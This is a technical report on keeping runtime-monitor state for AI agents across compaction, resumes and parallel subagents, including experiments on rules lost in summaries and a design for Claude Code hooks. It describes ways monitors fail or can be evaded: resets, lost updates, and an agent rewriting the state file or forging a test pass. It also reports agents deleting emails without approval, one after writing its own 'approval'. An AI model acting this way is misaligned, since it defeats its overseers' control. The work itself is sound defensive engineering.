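# Maintaining monitor state across parallel subagents and long-running agent sessions

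## What a runtime monitor stores about an agent's history

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading files, running commands, querying a database or issuing a refund. A runtime monitor is a program outside the model that checks whether the agent's actions obey a rule while the agent is still working. If it is in the right place, it can stop an action before it happens. The idea comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that is older than language models. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) explains that the field analyses single executions as they unfold and can do so without a model of the whole system. This suits agents because nobody can write down in advance everything a language model might do.

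Many useful rules concern the order, number or combination of actions, so a monitor checking them has to store something about past actions. The rule determines how much the monitor stores and what goes wrong if that information is lost.

### The machinery around the model

A language model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to run a named tool with certain arguments. The code around the model, called the harness, runs the tools, assembles the prompt and starts other agents. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent, the harness handles file access, shell execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. In Claude Code, a subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can read at one time) and returns a summary, while its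 tool calls stay out of the main agent's context.

A session is the group of events that a system treats as one history. An event is one recorded step, such as a tool call, its result or an approval. Resuming a session means continuing it after a stop or a crash. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, resuming reopens the session under the same identifier, whereas forking copies the history into a session with a new identifier. A monitor that files its records under the session identifier can therefore find them after a resume. After a fork, it will find no records of the agent's earlier history under the new identifier unless someone copies them there.

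When a long session outgrows the context window, the harness performs compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary or a selection. Instructions from early in the conversation can be lost this way. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an Anthropic engineering post about a hosted service for long tasks, separates the session from the context window. In that service, the session is an append-only log stored outside the harness, and when a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. Compaction shortens what the model reads but doesn't change the log. A monitor that works from the log is therefore unaffected, while a second language model that judges the agent by reading the same summarised conversation can miss whatever compaction removed.

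### Rules that one action cannot settle

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that must confirm a user's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera, and the agent fetched and disclosed the order details without first confirming the customer's identity. The agent was running under DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a language model to judge outputs against written policies. The same call to fetch the order details, with the same arguments, would have been fine after a successful identity check, so a checker that receives only the call cannot tell the two cases apart.

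Putting the rule in the prompt helps only somewhat. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the policies in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. Both reached 100% with Agent-C, a system built by Kamath and colleagues that checks each proposed call against a stored list of earlier calls and results. These models are a year old, and newer ones may well do better without a guardrail, but the logical point about single calls does not depend on the model.

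A software team might require that an agent deploy only if tests have passed since the last edit. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces agent policies at the operating-system level, reproduces a similar rule from a real project that kills a `git commit` unless `go test` has succeeded since the last write to any Go source file. The order of events matters because a test run from this morning is little evidence about code that the agent changed at noon. Logicians call such a rule a past-time temporal rule, meaning that whether it is satisfied now depends only on events up to now.

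### State, update, verdict

A monitor for such a rule has a state, an update function that takes the old state and the next event and returns the new state, and a function that derives a verdict from the state. Bollig writes this as a Moore machine $(Q, \iota, \delta, \lambda)$, where $Q$ is a finite set of states, $\iota$ the initial state, $\delta$ the update function and $\lambda$ the map from states to outputs. The monitor state is what the monitor stores about past events to judge the next one.

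For the deploy rule, one bit will do. In 2002 Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, showed how to compute past-time operators by looking a single step back. Write $S_n$ for the value of "no edit since a pass" after event $n$. Then

$$S_n = \text{pass}_n \lor (\lnot\,\text{edit}_n \land S_{n-1})$$

In words, the new value is true if this event is a test pass, or if this event is no edit and the old value was true. The value starts at 0, because no pass has occurred yet. On a short trace (the recorded events of a run, in order) it behaves like this:

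| Step | Event | Stored bit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edit | 0 | |
| 2 | tests fail | 0 | |
| 3 | edit | 0 | |
| 4 | tests pass | 1 | |
| 5 | read a file | 1 | |
| 6 | deploy | 1 | allow |
| 7 | edit | 0 | |
| 8 | deploy | 0 | block |
| 9 | tests pass | 1 | |
| 10 | deploy | 1 | allow |

Reading a file at step 5 is neither a pass nor an edit, so the bit doesn't change. The edit at step 7 resets it to 0. At step 8 the monitor needs only that 0 from the first seven events, and it would still need only one bit after seven thousand. The bit can replace the whole transcript for this rule, but it is useless for any other, so a team that adds a rule halfway through a session can't evaluate it over earlier events unless they were stored.

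Havelund and Roşu prove that their generated monitors need one bit per temporal operator, so memory depends on the size of the formula and stays constant as the trace grows. The formula in their worked example has nine subformulas, and its monitor carries three bits from one event to the next.

The events need careful definitions. A test command may also rewrite source files, say by reformatting them, which makes a single event both a pass and an edit. The recurrence above then sets the bit to 1. Havelund and Roşu also define an interval operator whose recurrence is "no edit now, and either a pass now or the old value". This version sets the bit to 0 and is probably the better choice for deployments. The pass must also come from the result of the test run, since the tool call that starts the tests doesn't show whether they passed.

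### Two ways to hold the past

Some current agent monitors store the full trace instead of compressing it. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for procedural rules about the order, frequency and arguments of tool calls. Before each call, its online checker appends the proposed call to the stored trace and evaluates the rules over the whole trace. Rules such as "every opened file must eventually be closed" have to wait until the run ends, because a later call could still satisfy them.

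The paper's measurements suggest that agents have more trouble with the order of tool calls than with their number. Across seven models and twelve synthetic workflows, the models satisfied between 86% and 98% of the checks on how often a tool ran, but only 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall sequence. When the monitor blocked violating calls with a warning, compliance rose for five of the models and fell slightly for two Qwen models. The largest gain was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rose from 0.596 to 0.867 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tools did only integer arithmetic, so the figures may not carry over to messier work. Blocking calls also requires the monitor to store state beyond what it needs to check the rules. It must keep the last call it blocked, because if the model's next call repeats that call exactly, the monitor treats it as a deliberate override and allows it. A stricter setting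 ends the run after repeated violations, so it needs a counter.

AgentLTL's basic ordering predicate, `Before(test, deploy)`, compares the first occurrence of each tool. An agent that tests, edits and then deploys satisfies it, even though the agent hasn't tested since the edit.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) instead compiles each rule into a small automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that needs one table lookup per event. Basic rules such as "never call this tool" take two or three states. "Within k steps" takes k+2 because the automaton has to count the steps. All 15 of the paper's safety policies, from areas such as privacy, communication and compliance, could be written in a language with seven forms, and none needed past-time operators.

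That result is encouraging about the size of monitor state but less so about the choice of operators. The paper acknowledges that its authors wrote the 15 policies themselves and made sure all seven forms appeared. Its policy for deployment approval is "if a deploy occurs, an approval must follow", which an agent can satisfy by deploying first and getting approval afterwards. A team that wants approval beforehand needs a rule about the past, which needs no more monitor state. The test-edit-deploy rule, for example, is an automaton with two states for a monitor that blocks, and a third, "violated", for one that only reports.

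### Rules that need more than a bit

A monitor needs a counter to limit the number of refunds and a running sum to limit their total value. Plain past-time logic deals only in true and false, so it cannot add things up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes this point about rates over a rolling window and recommends a logic with aggregation.

A monitor needs timestamps to check a rule with a time window. If the deploy rule required a pass within the last hour, the monitor would have to store when the pass occurred. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (Demir and Ulus, 2026), an untimed "since" uses constant storage and is updated from its own previous value, while a timed one must maintain a set of marked time points whose size depends on the trace and the window's bounds. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes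 a smart-building case in which starting a compressor was a violation only because the damper had opened four hours earlier and the window was three hours. On recorded agent traces, however, the same study found that its general rules involved little temporal complexity and mostly detected a type of action. Timed rules also depend on which clock the monitor uses. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) takes the time from the provider of the governed service and ignores the caller's clock, which is sensible when the caller is the agent being monitored.

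Some rules compare values. In the customer-service case, the user identified by a successful identity check must own the order, so the monitor has to store the user's identifier. For a careful deploy rule, the monitor would likewise store which version of the code passed and compare it with the version being deployed. Some facts are not in the agent's history. To check that a refund goes back to the original payment method, Agent-C looks up the method in the order's record. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* describes the store's contents more generally as the facts that policies may use, such as remaining capacity, histories and approvals, and not the entire application state.

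### What a reset does

Suppose the monitor restarts between steps 4 and 6 of the trace and resets to its initial value, 0. It then blocks the legitimate deploy at step 6. A rule that requires earlier evidence wrongly blocks actions when the monitor has lost that evidence. This error is a nuisance, but it is visible, and the agent can fix it by running the tests again.

Some rules forbid an action after an earlier event. For example, once an agent has read customer records, it may not post to a public website. The monitor stores a bit that starts at 0 and changes to 1 at the first read. If a reset returns the bit to 0, the monitor allows the post. A reset also makes count limits too permissive. An agent that is allowed three refunds and has issued two before the reset can issue three more, for a total of five. Neither failure produces an error message, and the monitor's own verdicts show no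 violation.

No single default value works for both kinds of rule. Starting every "has read customer records" bit at 1 would stop the leak, but it would also block every new session from posting anything. After a reset, the monitor can't distinguish "this never happened" from "no record of whether this happened". For such cases, Bollig's monitors can return a question mark instead of true or false, and after a reset that is often the only accurate verdict. Someone still has to decide whether the monitor should block an action when the verdict is a question mark.

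Havelund and Roşu met a mild form of the problem, since a monitor can be attached to a program that is already running. Their "best guess" was that the program had been in its current state all along. That is a poor guess for an agent that comes back after forty edits. How poor depends on which version of their operators a rule uses. The strong version requires a test pass, while the weak version also accepts a history with no edits. A team that often deploys untouched code would naturally choose the weak version, but after a reset that version lets edited, untested code through.

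Restoring an old copy of the state can be worse than restoring none. If the monitor saves its bit after step 4, crashes after the edit at step 7, and then restores the saved value of 1, it will allow the deploy at step 8, which it should block.

### Four problems

All of this assumes one agent, one monitor and one unbroken history, and even recent systems mostly assume the same. *Tether* (2026), for example, infers a coding agent's actions from its system calls but leaves subagents, action counts and rate limits to future work. It caught every violation in the runs whose actions it could model, with a false alarm rate of 2.3% to 5.0%. Long sessions and parallel subagents cause four kinds of problems.

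State is lost when a crash, a resume or a compaction causes the reset just described. Compaction can also remove the safety rule itself from the summary that the model continues to read. Histories get mixed when two subagents work on separate branches and the monitor keeps one bit for both, so that a pass on one branch allows a deploy from the other. To keep them separate, the monitor needs to label each event with its scope, which is the task, session or agent the event belongs to.

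When subagents share state, monitoring each one separately causes errors. If two subagents draw on one allowance of three refunds and each has its own counter, they can issue six. They need a common counter that prevents two simultaneous calls from both taking the last refund. Divided observation means that no monitor receives all the events, for example because edits happen on one machine and tests on another. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that merges a change after receiving news of a test pass, while news of a later failure is still on its way. A log sorted by sending time puts the failure before the merge, although the merging agent had not received it. To recover which news had reached which agent, the messages must carry extra information, such as vector clocks, which count the events known to each sender.

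## What compaction removes: the ConstraintRot experiments

Many agents run without a monitor that reads the session log. Their operators write the rules into the context and rely on the model to follow them and keep track of what has happened so far. Compaction rewrites that context, including both the rules and the record of earlier events. Several experiments from 2026 measured what compaction removes and how often the agent then breaks a rule.

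### How a harness compacts a context

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the loop that most coding agents share. The harness starts with a system prompt (standing instructions) and descriptions of the tools. It appends every user message, model response and tool result, and sends the whole history to the model at each step. The history's length is limited by a budget of tokens (words or pieces of words), which in OpenAI's Codex is somewhat smaller than the context window. When the history exceeds the budget, the harness sends it to a model with a fixed request for a summary. This model call is the summarizer. The summary replaces the history, and from the next step on the agent's model reads only the summary and whatever comes after it. The next compaction works on a history that begins with a summary.

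The harness usually keeps the full transcript in storage, so it could in principle summarise from the original each time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to turn 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes, which is too expensive and slow to repeat for every user question.

Harnesses differ in which part of the history they replace. According to *Compaction*, a page in Anthropic's API documentation, the service by default triggers compaction at 150,000 tokens, then drops every message before the summary. The default prompt lists "the state, next steps, learnings etc." as things to include, but not rules. A newer option, described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, keeps the last few turns word for word. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, also leaves recent messages intact. Inspect, the evaluation framework from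 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps system and input messages and summarises the rest.

### The rule, the evidence and the monitor's state

If compaction runs just after a new edit and the summary omits the deploy rule, the agent may deploy because nothing in its context forbids it.

The summary might instead keep the rule but lose the evidence needed to apply it. "Tests pass, ready to deploy" was true before the edit, and an agent that reads this line will apply the rule to an outdated test result. Tirmazi and colleagues describe an agent that patches a file and runs the tests, whose long output triggers compaction. If the summary leaves out that output, the agent knows that it made a fix but not whether the tests failed.

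Some teams may also ask the model to keep the monitor state in the context, for instance in a running line like "refunds issued: 2". If the summary drops that line, this has the same effect as resetting a monitor's counter. Copying the rule's text back after compaction does not restore a lost count or a lost edit. Nearly all the experiments so far concern the loss of the rule itself.

### Nine tasks and seven models

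*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) introduces a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Each session begins with a rule, continues with harmless work that fills the context past its budget, and ends with a request that the agent would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. In one task, the rule forbids emailing outside addresses and the final request calls for such an email. The request contains all the data the agent needs, so a refusal should come from the rule and not from missing information. The agent responds with a single tool call, and a program rather than a language model checks the call's arguments, such as the recipient's domain, for violations.

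Five of the nine tasks use "soft" rules, which a model would have no reason to follow unless told to. These rules cover outside email, the language of emails, the channel for status reports, the cloud region for deployments and a $100 spending limit. The other four tasks concern actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen ran each task three times with seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Some conditions involve an attacker, because content that an agent reads can also cause a summarizer to drop a rule.

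| Model | No rule given | Rule in full context | Rule, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke the rule when it was fully visible, but after one compaction the violation rate was 30%. Most of the increase came from soft rules, whose violation rate rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse unprompted. The 30% also depends on the summary's length limit, which Chen deliberately made tight. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88% and cut violations from 28% to 7%.

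DeepSeek committed 16 violations in 27 episodes after compaction, compared with 10 in 27 when it had never received the rules. Chen suggests that a summary makes the pending task look normal while omitting the objection to it. That may be right, but the samples are small.

The better evidence comes from comparing episodes by whether the rule survived compaction. For five of the models, a language model judged whether each compacted context still contained the rule, including contexts from the attack conditions. The violation rate was zero in the 90 episodes where the rule survived and 38% in the 315 where it didn't. When a simple keyword search labelled the contexts for all seven models, the rates were 1% and 43%. That 43% is close to the 47% for models that never received a rule, so an agent that has lost its rule behaves roughly like one that never had it. The survival labels are less reliable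 than the violation counts, since the judge and the keyword search disagreed on 17% of the episodes they both labelled. A majority vote of three judges on a smaller sample produced the same split, though one of the three was useless because it labelled every context "dropped".

### Where the rule sits and which model summarises

Chen also put the same rule in different parts of the context, using three models and the five soft tasks. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a standing user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, because the harness preserved that message.

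In an ordinary coding project, compaction can remove one rule and keep another that looks just as permanent in the repository. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, rules tied to particular file paths and instruction files in subfolders load into the message history, and compaction summarises them away with everything else. A rule that has to persist belongs in the `CLAUDE.md` file at the project's root.

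To separate the effect of the model that writes the summary from that of the model that acts on it, Chen paired each of three summarizers with each of three actors and ran 15 episodes per pair on the soft tasks.

| Summarizer | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked robust in the main experiment because of its summaries. As an agent working from a DeepSeek summary, it broke the rule in 53% of episodes. Averaged over the table, changing the summarizer moves the violation rate by up to 51 percentage points, and changing the agent moves it by up to 26. Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summarizer and not the agent is therefore slightly too strong. With the same DeepSeek summarizer, the three agents' violation rates ranged from 33% to 93%. Still, a team that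 switches to a cheaper model for summaries is also changing how well its agent obeys rules.

### Deletion or length?

Compaction happens in long sessions, and models tend to follow instructions less reliably as the context grows, so some of the violations might come from length alone. Chen tested this on GLM with edited summaries. GLM never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. When the rule was cut from a summary, GLM broke it 60% of the time. Putting the rule back into the same summary returned the rate to 0%. The two summaries differ only in the rule, so length can't explain the difference in violations.

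But 5,900 tokens is a short context for a current agent, so the experiment doesn't show that long contexts are harmless. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on histories of about 100,000 tokens. The model had to choose between an answer that respected a user's constraint and one that violated it. With the constraint somewhere in the full history, it chose correctly in 59% to 71% of cases, depending on the type of session, compared with 46% to 51% when there was no constraint. When a short summary replaced the history and the constraint came directly after it, the model chose correctly in at least 93% of cases.

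Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, made the same comparison on simulated operations work with five models. They counted a violation only if an unauthorised action changed the environment. In 100 runs per condition, the violation rate was 0% when agents worked from the full context, 0% when they worked from a summary that kept the limits on their authority, and 87% when the summary omitted those limits.

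In one task, the operator asked the agent to prepare a rollback of a failed deployment without executing it, and to wait for the release owner if a staged check failed. After the check failed, an agent whose summary lacked that restriction executed the rollback on its next turn, while the same model with the restriction in its summary asked the release owner.

The 87% is the violation rate after Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the limits, so it doesn't measure how often compaction removes them. It comes from the four task areas, out of ten, with the highest rates. Across all ten, the rate was 62%, and it fell to 0% when the researchers restored the limits.

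In a further experiment on six other task areas, agents whose limits were still in context overstepped them in 9% of the runs that offered an unauthorised tool. Agents without such a tool committed no violations, even if they had lost their limits. This supports using a monitor that can block unauthorised tool calls, since blocking works even when the limits are no longer in the agent's context.

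### How often summarizers drop a rule

Wang and colleagues measured how often constraints survive compaction, using a test suite called ConPACT. They wrote 15 constraints, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them, and inserted each one into the first user message of 50 long histories. They did this for chat, tool-using and research sessions. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints.

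That average combines very different results. A method that keeps only the last five turns will lose a constraint from the first one. On longer histories, GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's summary prompt kept 98% of constraints in research sessions, 88% in tool-using sessions and 7% in chats. The prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, so a labelled section helps but can't be relied on. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept none in the chats. Those chats were unusually hard because each one joins about 128 separate conversations. On 126 real constraints from GitHub issues, no method kept more than 29%.

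Truncation to the last five turns lost nearly every inserted constraint, even though it rewrote nothing. Chen likewise found the most violations (38%) when the harness simply dropped the oldest turns, and none when it kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule. These results count against *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which suggests that constraints are lost when a context is rewritten, not when it is shortened.

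### What a summary can guarantee

Tirmazi and colleagues ask how long a summary has to be before it can answer a given set of later questions. They treat compaction as a one-way message. Alice has the whole history and sends Bob a message of at most $B$ bits. Bob then receives a question that Alice couldn't foresee, and has to answer it from her message alone. Alice plays the summarizer and Bob the model that reads the summary. Their theorem states that the smallest workable budget for an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ is

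$$B_{\min}(\epsilon) = R^{\rightarrow}_{\epsilon}(\Pi)$$

where $\Pi$ is the communication problem and the right-hand side is its one-way communication complexity, the length of the shortest message that suffices. The proof is short, because a compaction method and a one-way protocol consist of the same two functions, one that writes the message and one that reads it. The benefit is that decades of results on communication now apply to summaries.

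One bit is enough for the deploy rule because the question is known in advance, but other rules need more. Suppose an agent may pay only vendors that a manager approved earlier in the session. To answer correctly for any vendor, the summary must specify the approved set exactly, which takes at least $N \log_2(|U|/N)$ bits for $N$ approved vendors out of $|U|$ possible ones. For 100 out of a million, that is about 1,330 bits. That is little storage, but no prompt can make a shorter summary work for every possible set.

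The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model's summary will be as good as the best possible one. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8, a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, and the error rate after compaction was between 50% and 56%, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it was 2%. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, would have erred about a third of the time at the same size as the summary. This was one service and one prompt, but the result suggests that a prose summary is a poor place to keep an exact list of approvals.

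The theorem covers a single compaction. Each later compaction starts from the previous summary, so it can only lose more information. In Chen's repeated test, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

### Copying the rules back

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps the rules in a separate buffer that the summarizer never touches. The harness reinserts them word for word after each compaction, which adds about 47 tokens. With pinning, violations fell to 0% for all seven models. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious. In a test with three models, they completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the original context.

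Rules have to be identified before they can be pinned. Wang and colleagues used a small language model that reads each user message and adds any lasting constraint to a list. The list captured over 90% of constraints in all three types of session. It did worst on constraints about actions, at 88%, which are the ones a monitor would most often enforce. Pinned rules can also be overridden. A forged "operator" message that claimed to replace them raised violations from 0% to 17%, and labelling the rules as operator-pinned only reduced this to 10%.

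A test by Wang and colleagues shows a more basic limit, which is that an agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. They asked an agent to go through an inbox of 460 emails and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of 100, and still did so in 13 when the next user message repeated the instruction. The 100 sessions continued from only 20 different summaries, so these rates are rough. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote a statement resembling approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The rule was back in the context, but nothing outside the model recorded whether the user had approved.

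ConstraintRot couldn't have revealed this problem, because a checker can judge each of its nine rules from a single tool call by looking at the recipient, the region or the price. Pinning's 0% was therefore measured only on rules for which a monitor needs no memory. From a pinned copy of the deploy rule, the agent can see that the tests must have passed since the last edit, but not whether they have.

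A harness could also pin the answer, as a line such as "tests passed since last edit: no". A program would have to update that line after every edit and test run, and that program is a monitor. The monitor can show the agent a copy of its state after each compaction, for instance through the hooks that Claude Code runs at that point. The decision to block a deployment should depend on the stored original, which neither the summarizer nor the agent can rewrite.

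## Keeping state in Claude Code hooks and rebuilding it from logs

Users can attach a monitor to Claude Code through hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as before a tool call or after a compaction. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the harness sends the hook a JSON description of the event, and the hook returns an exit code or a JSON decision. If a hook that runs before a tool call exits with code 2, Claude Code cancels the call and passes the hook's error message to the model.

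A hook can be a shell command, a request to a web server or a prompt to another model. A shell-command hook starts as a new process for each event and keeps nothing in memory afterwards, so it has to store the monitor state elsewhere, such as in a file.

### Events and identifiers

Claude Code has more than 30 hook events. These matter most to a monitor with memory:

| Event | When it fires | What the hook receives |
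|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | before a tool call, which it can block | tool name, arguments, `tool_use_id` |
| `PostToolUse` | after a call succeeds | the same, plus the result |
| `PostToolUseFailure` | after a call fails | the same, with an error in place of the result |
| `SubagentStart` | when a subagent starts or resumes | `agent_id`, `agent_type` |
| `SubagentStop` | when a subagent finishes | the same, plus the path of its transcript |
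| `PreCompact` | before compaction, which it can block | whether a user or the harness triggered it |
| `PostCompact` | after compaction | the same, plus the summary |
| `SessionStart` | when a session starts, resumes or forks, and after a compaction or `/clear` | `source`, which gives the reason |

Every event carries a `session_id`, and the `tool_use_id` links the start of a tool call to its result. Hooks also run inside subagents, where the input includes an `agent_id` that is absent for the main agent's calls. The `agent_type` can't replace the `agent_id`, because subagents of the same type share the same `agent_type` and a main session can have one too. None of the common fields is a timestamp or a sequence number, so a monitor that needs either has to add it.

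Despite their names, `SubagentStart` also fires when an existing subagent resumes, and `SessionStart` also fires after every compaction. A hook that clears its state at either event would lose state it should keep. A hook should create a new record only if none exists.

A resumed session keeps its identifier, but a forked session gets a new one. The `SessionStart` hook's input lists the source as "fork" but has no documented field for the parent's identifier, so the hook can't use that input to look up the parent's records. It can still rebuild the state from the copied history.

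A hook that shows the model a copy of the monitor state after a compaction should run at `SessionStart`, because `PostCompact` hooks can't add text to the context. Text that a hook added mid-session can be outdated when the session resumes, because Claude Code reinserts the saved text without rerunning the hook. For example, an old "tests passed" may reappear after someone has changed the code. A `SessionStart` hook runs again on resume and can supply the current value.

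### What hooks miss

Some actions don't trigger the hook a monitor relies on. If a user types `@customers.csv` in a prompt, Claude Code by default inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so no `PreToolUse` hook fires. A monitor that forbids public posts after the agent has read customer records would leave its bit for that read at 0. An administrator can deny read access to such files or turn off the insertion.

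A hook that matches only the `Edit` and `Write` tools misses files that the agent changes with a shell command such as `sed -i`. Claude Code can attach a list of files changed by a shell command, but Anthropic calls the list best effort and advises against using it to enforce policy.

Approvals are harder to record. `PermissionRequest` fires when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission, but its input has no `tool_use_id`, and Claude Code fires no event when the user approves. A monitor can infer approval if the call then runs, although another hook may have granted the permission.

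By default, if a hook crashes, times out or points to a missing script, Claude Code usually carries out the action anyway. It normally does the same when a hook returns exit code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure. A monitor that enforces a rule therefore needs the setting `onFailure: "block"`, available since version 2.1.295, which makes Claude Code cancel a tool call when its `PreToolUse` hook fails.

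The documentation's version notes list some gaps that Anthropic has since closed. Before version 2.1.319, `PostToolUse` hooks didn't start if the user interrupted the turn with a message, so a monitor could miss an edit that had already happened. Pressing Esc still cancels these hooks immediately. Before version 2.1.314, hooks for the shell tool didn't run on shell commands that the agent started through the separate Monitor tool. From version 2.1.105 until a fix in 2.1.284, Claude Code ignored one form of "block" decision from hooks that handle requests for user input.

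### The deploy rule as a hook

The one-bit monitor for the deploy rule treats a test run as instantaneous, but a run can take minutes, and a subagent may edit a file in the meantime. A hook can detect such edits by keeping two numbers in its state file. `edits` goes up whenever an edit starts or ends, and `tested` holds the value that `edits` had when the last successful test run began. The agent may deploy only if the two are equal.

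| Event | Call | What the hook does |
|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | edit | adds 1 to `edits` |
| `PostToolUse` or `PostToolUseFailure` | edit | adds 1 to `edits` |
| `PreToolUse` | test command | saves the current `edits` under the call's `tool_use_id` |
| `PostToolUse` | test command | copies the saved value to `tested` |
| `PreToolUse` | deploy command | exits with code 2 unless `tested` equals `edits` |

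At the start `tested` is empty, so the hook blocks deployment until the tests have passed once.

The hook counts each edit before it happens because a `PostToolUse` hook can't undo an edit. If the hook counted edits only afterwards and then failed, the state file would still show a valid test pass. When the hook counts first and `onFailure` is set to "block", Claude Code cancels any edit that the hook can't record. The hook counts each edit again afterwards in case the edit was still under way when the tests began.

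`PostToolUse` fires for a test command only if the command succeeds, but a command can succeed even when the tests fail. For example, `npm test || true` always exits with status 0, so the hook should accept only the exact test command. It should also ignore background test runs, because the tool call returns before they finish.

To catch edits made through the shell, the hook can count every shell command as an edit unless it is on a list of harmless ones. This will block some legitimate deployments. A more precise method is to hash the source files when the tests start, hash them again before deployment, and compare the results. This also detects changes that a person made in a text editor.

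Each working copy of the code should have one state file, shared by all sessions and agents working in it. If each subagent had its own file, an edit by one would not cancel a test pass by another, even though both work on the same code. Subagents can also work in separate worktrees, and each worktree needs its own state file because it is a separate working copy of the repository. The hook can find the right file from the current directory, which is in the `cwd` field of its input.

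### Two hooks running at once

Claude Code runs `PostToolUse` hooks concurrently when the model makes several tool calls at once, and parallel subagents also trigger hooks concurrently, so two hook processes can overwrite each other's changes.

Suppose subagent B starts an edit, which raises `edits` to 7. While the edit is under way, subagent A starts the tests, so the hook saves 7 for that run. The edit and the tests finish at about the same time, and two hook processes start. `tested` is still 5 from an earlier run.

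| Step | Hook after A's tests | Hook after B's edit | `edits`, `tested` in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 7, 5 | | 7, 5 |
| 2 | | reads 7, 5 | 7, 5 |
| 3 | | writes 8, 5 | 8, 5 |
| 4 | writes 7, 7 | | 7, 7 |

The hook that runs after A's tests writes back the old value of `edits` and erases the second count of B's edit, an error known as a lost update. The two numbers are now equal, so the agent can deploy even though the tests may have run on code without B's change.

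An exclusive lock prevents this. Each hook process takes the lock before it reads the file and releases it after writing the new version, so the other process has to wait. If the test hook goes first, the file changes to 7, 7 and then 8, 7. If the edit hook goes first, the file changes to 8, 5 and then 8, 7. The deployment is correctly blocked in either order. Locking only the write would not help, because both processes could still have read the old numbers.

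A database transaction does the same job if it takes the write lock before the first read, as `BEGIN IMMEDIATE` does in SQLite, a single-file database. The transaction also protects against a crash halfway through a write. With a plain file, the hook can get this protection by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one.

Hooks run in the order they acquire the lock, which may not be the order in which the tools finished. A single bit could therefore end up with the wrong value. If the edit finished after the test but its hook ran first, the test hook would then set the bit to 1.

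Another subagent could also edit a file after the check but before the deploy command reads it, because the hook releases its lock when it exits. To keep such an edit out of the deployment, the team can deploy a specific commit that has passed the tests instead of whatever is in the working directory.

### Keeping the agent away from the file

Anthropic warns that shell-command hooks run with the user's full permissions. Without a sandbox, the agent's own shell commands usually run under the same account. An agent that can write the state file can set `tested` equal to `edits` and deploy. Even an agent with no malicious intent may do this to finish its task, or may delete the file while cleaning up.

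The agent must not be able to change the hook's script or settings either. Claude Code normally applies changes to hooks in settings files while running, and one setting turns all hooks off. Hooks in an organisation's managed settings are safer because user and project settings can't disable them.

It is better to run the monitor as a service under a separate account and have the hooks send it events over HTTP, so the agent can't write the state file directly. But if the agent's shell can reach the service and read the access token, the agent can send a false report that the tests passed, so the token must also be kept where the agent can't read it.

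### Two ways to recover

After a crash, the monitor can rebuild its state from a log by starting from the initial state and applying its update function to every event. Alternatively, it can load a saved copy of the state, called a snapshot, and apply only the later events. In Bollig's notation, with $\delta^*$ for applying the update function to a series of events,

$$\delta^*(\iota, e_1 \ldots e_n) = \delta^*\big(\delta^*(\iota, e_1 \ldots e_k),\; e_{k+1} \ldots e_n\big)$$

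The left side is full replay, and the inner term on the right is a snapshot taken after event $k$. The two sides agree if the snapshot records $k$ correctly. In the ten-step trace at the start of this report, a snapshot after step 4 holds the value 1, and replaying steps 5 to 7 changes the value to 0. The monitor then correctly blocks the deployment at step 8.

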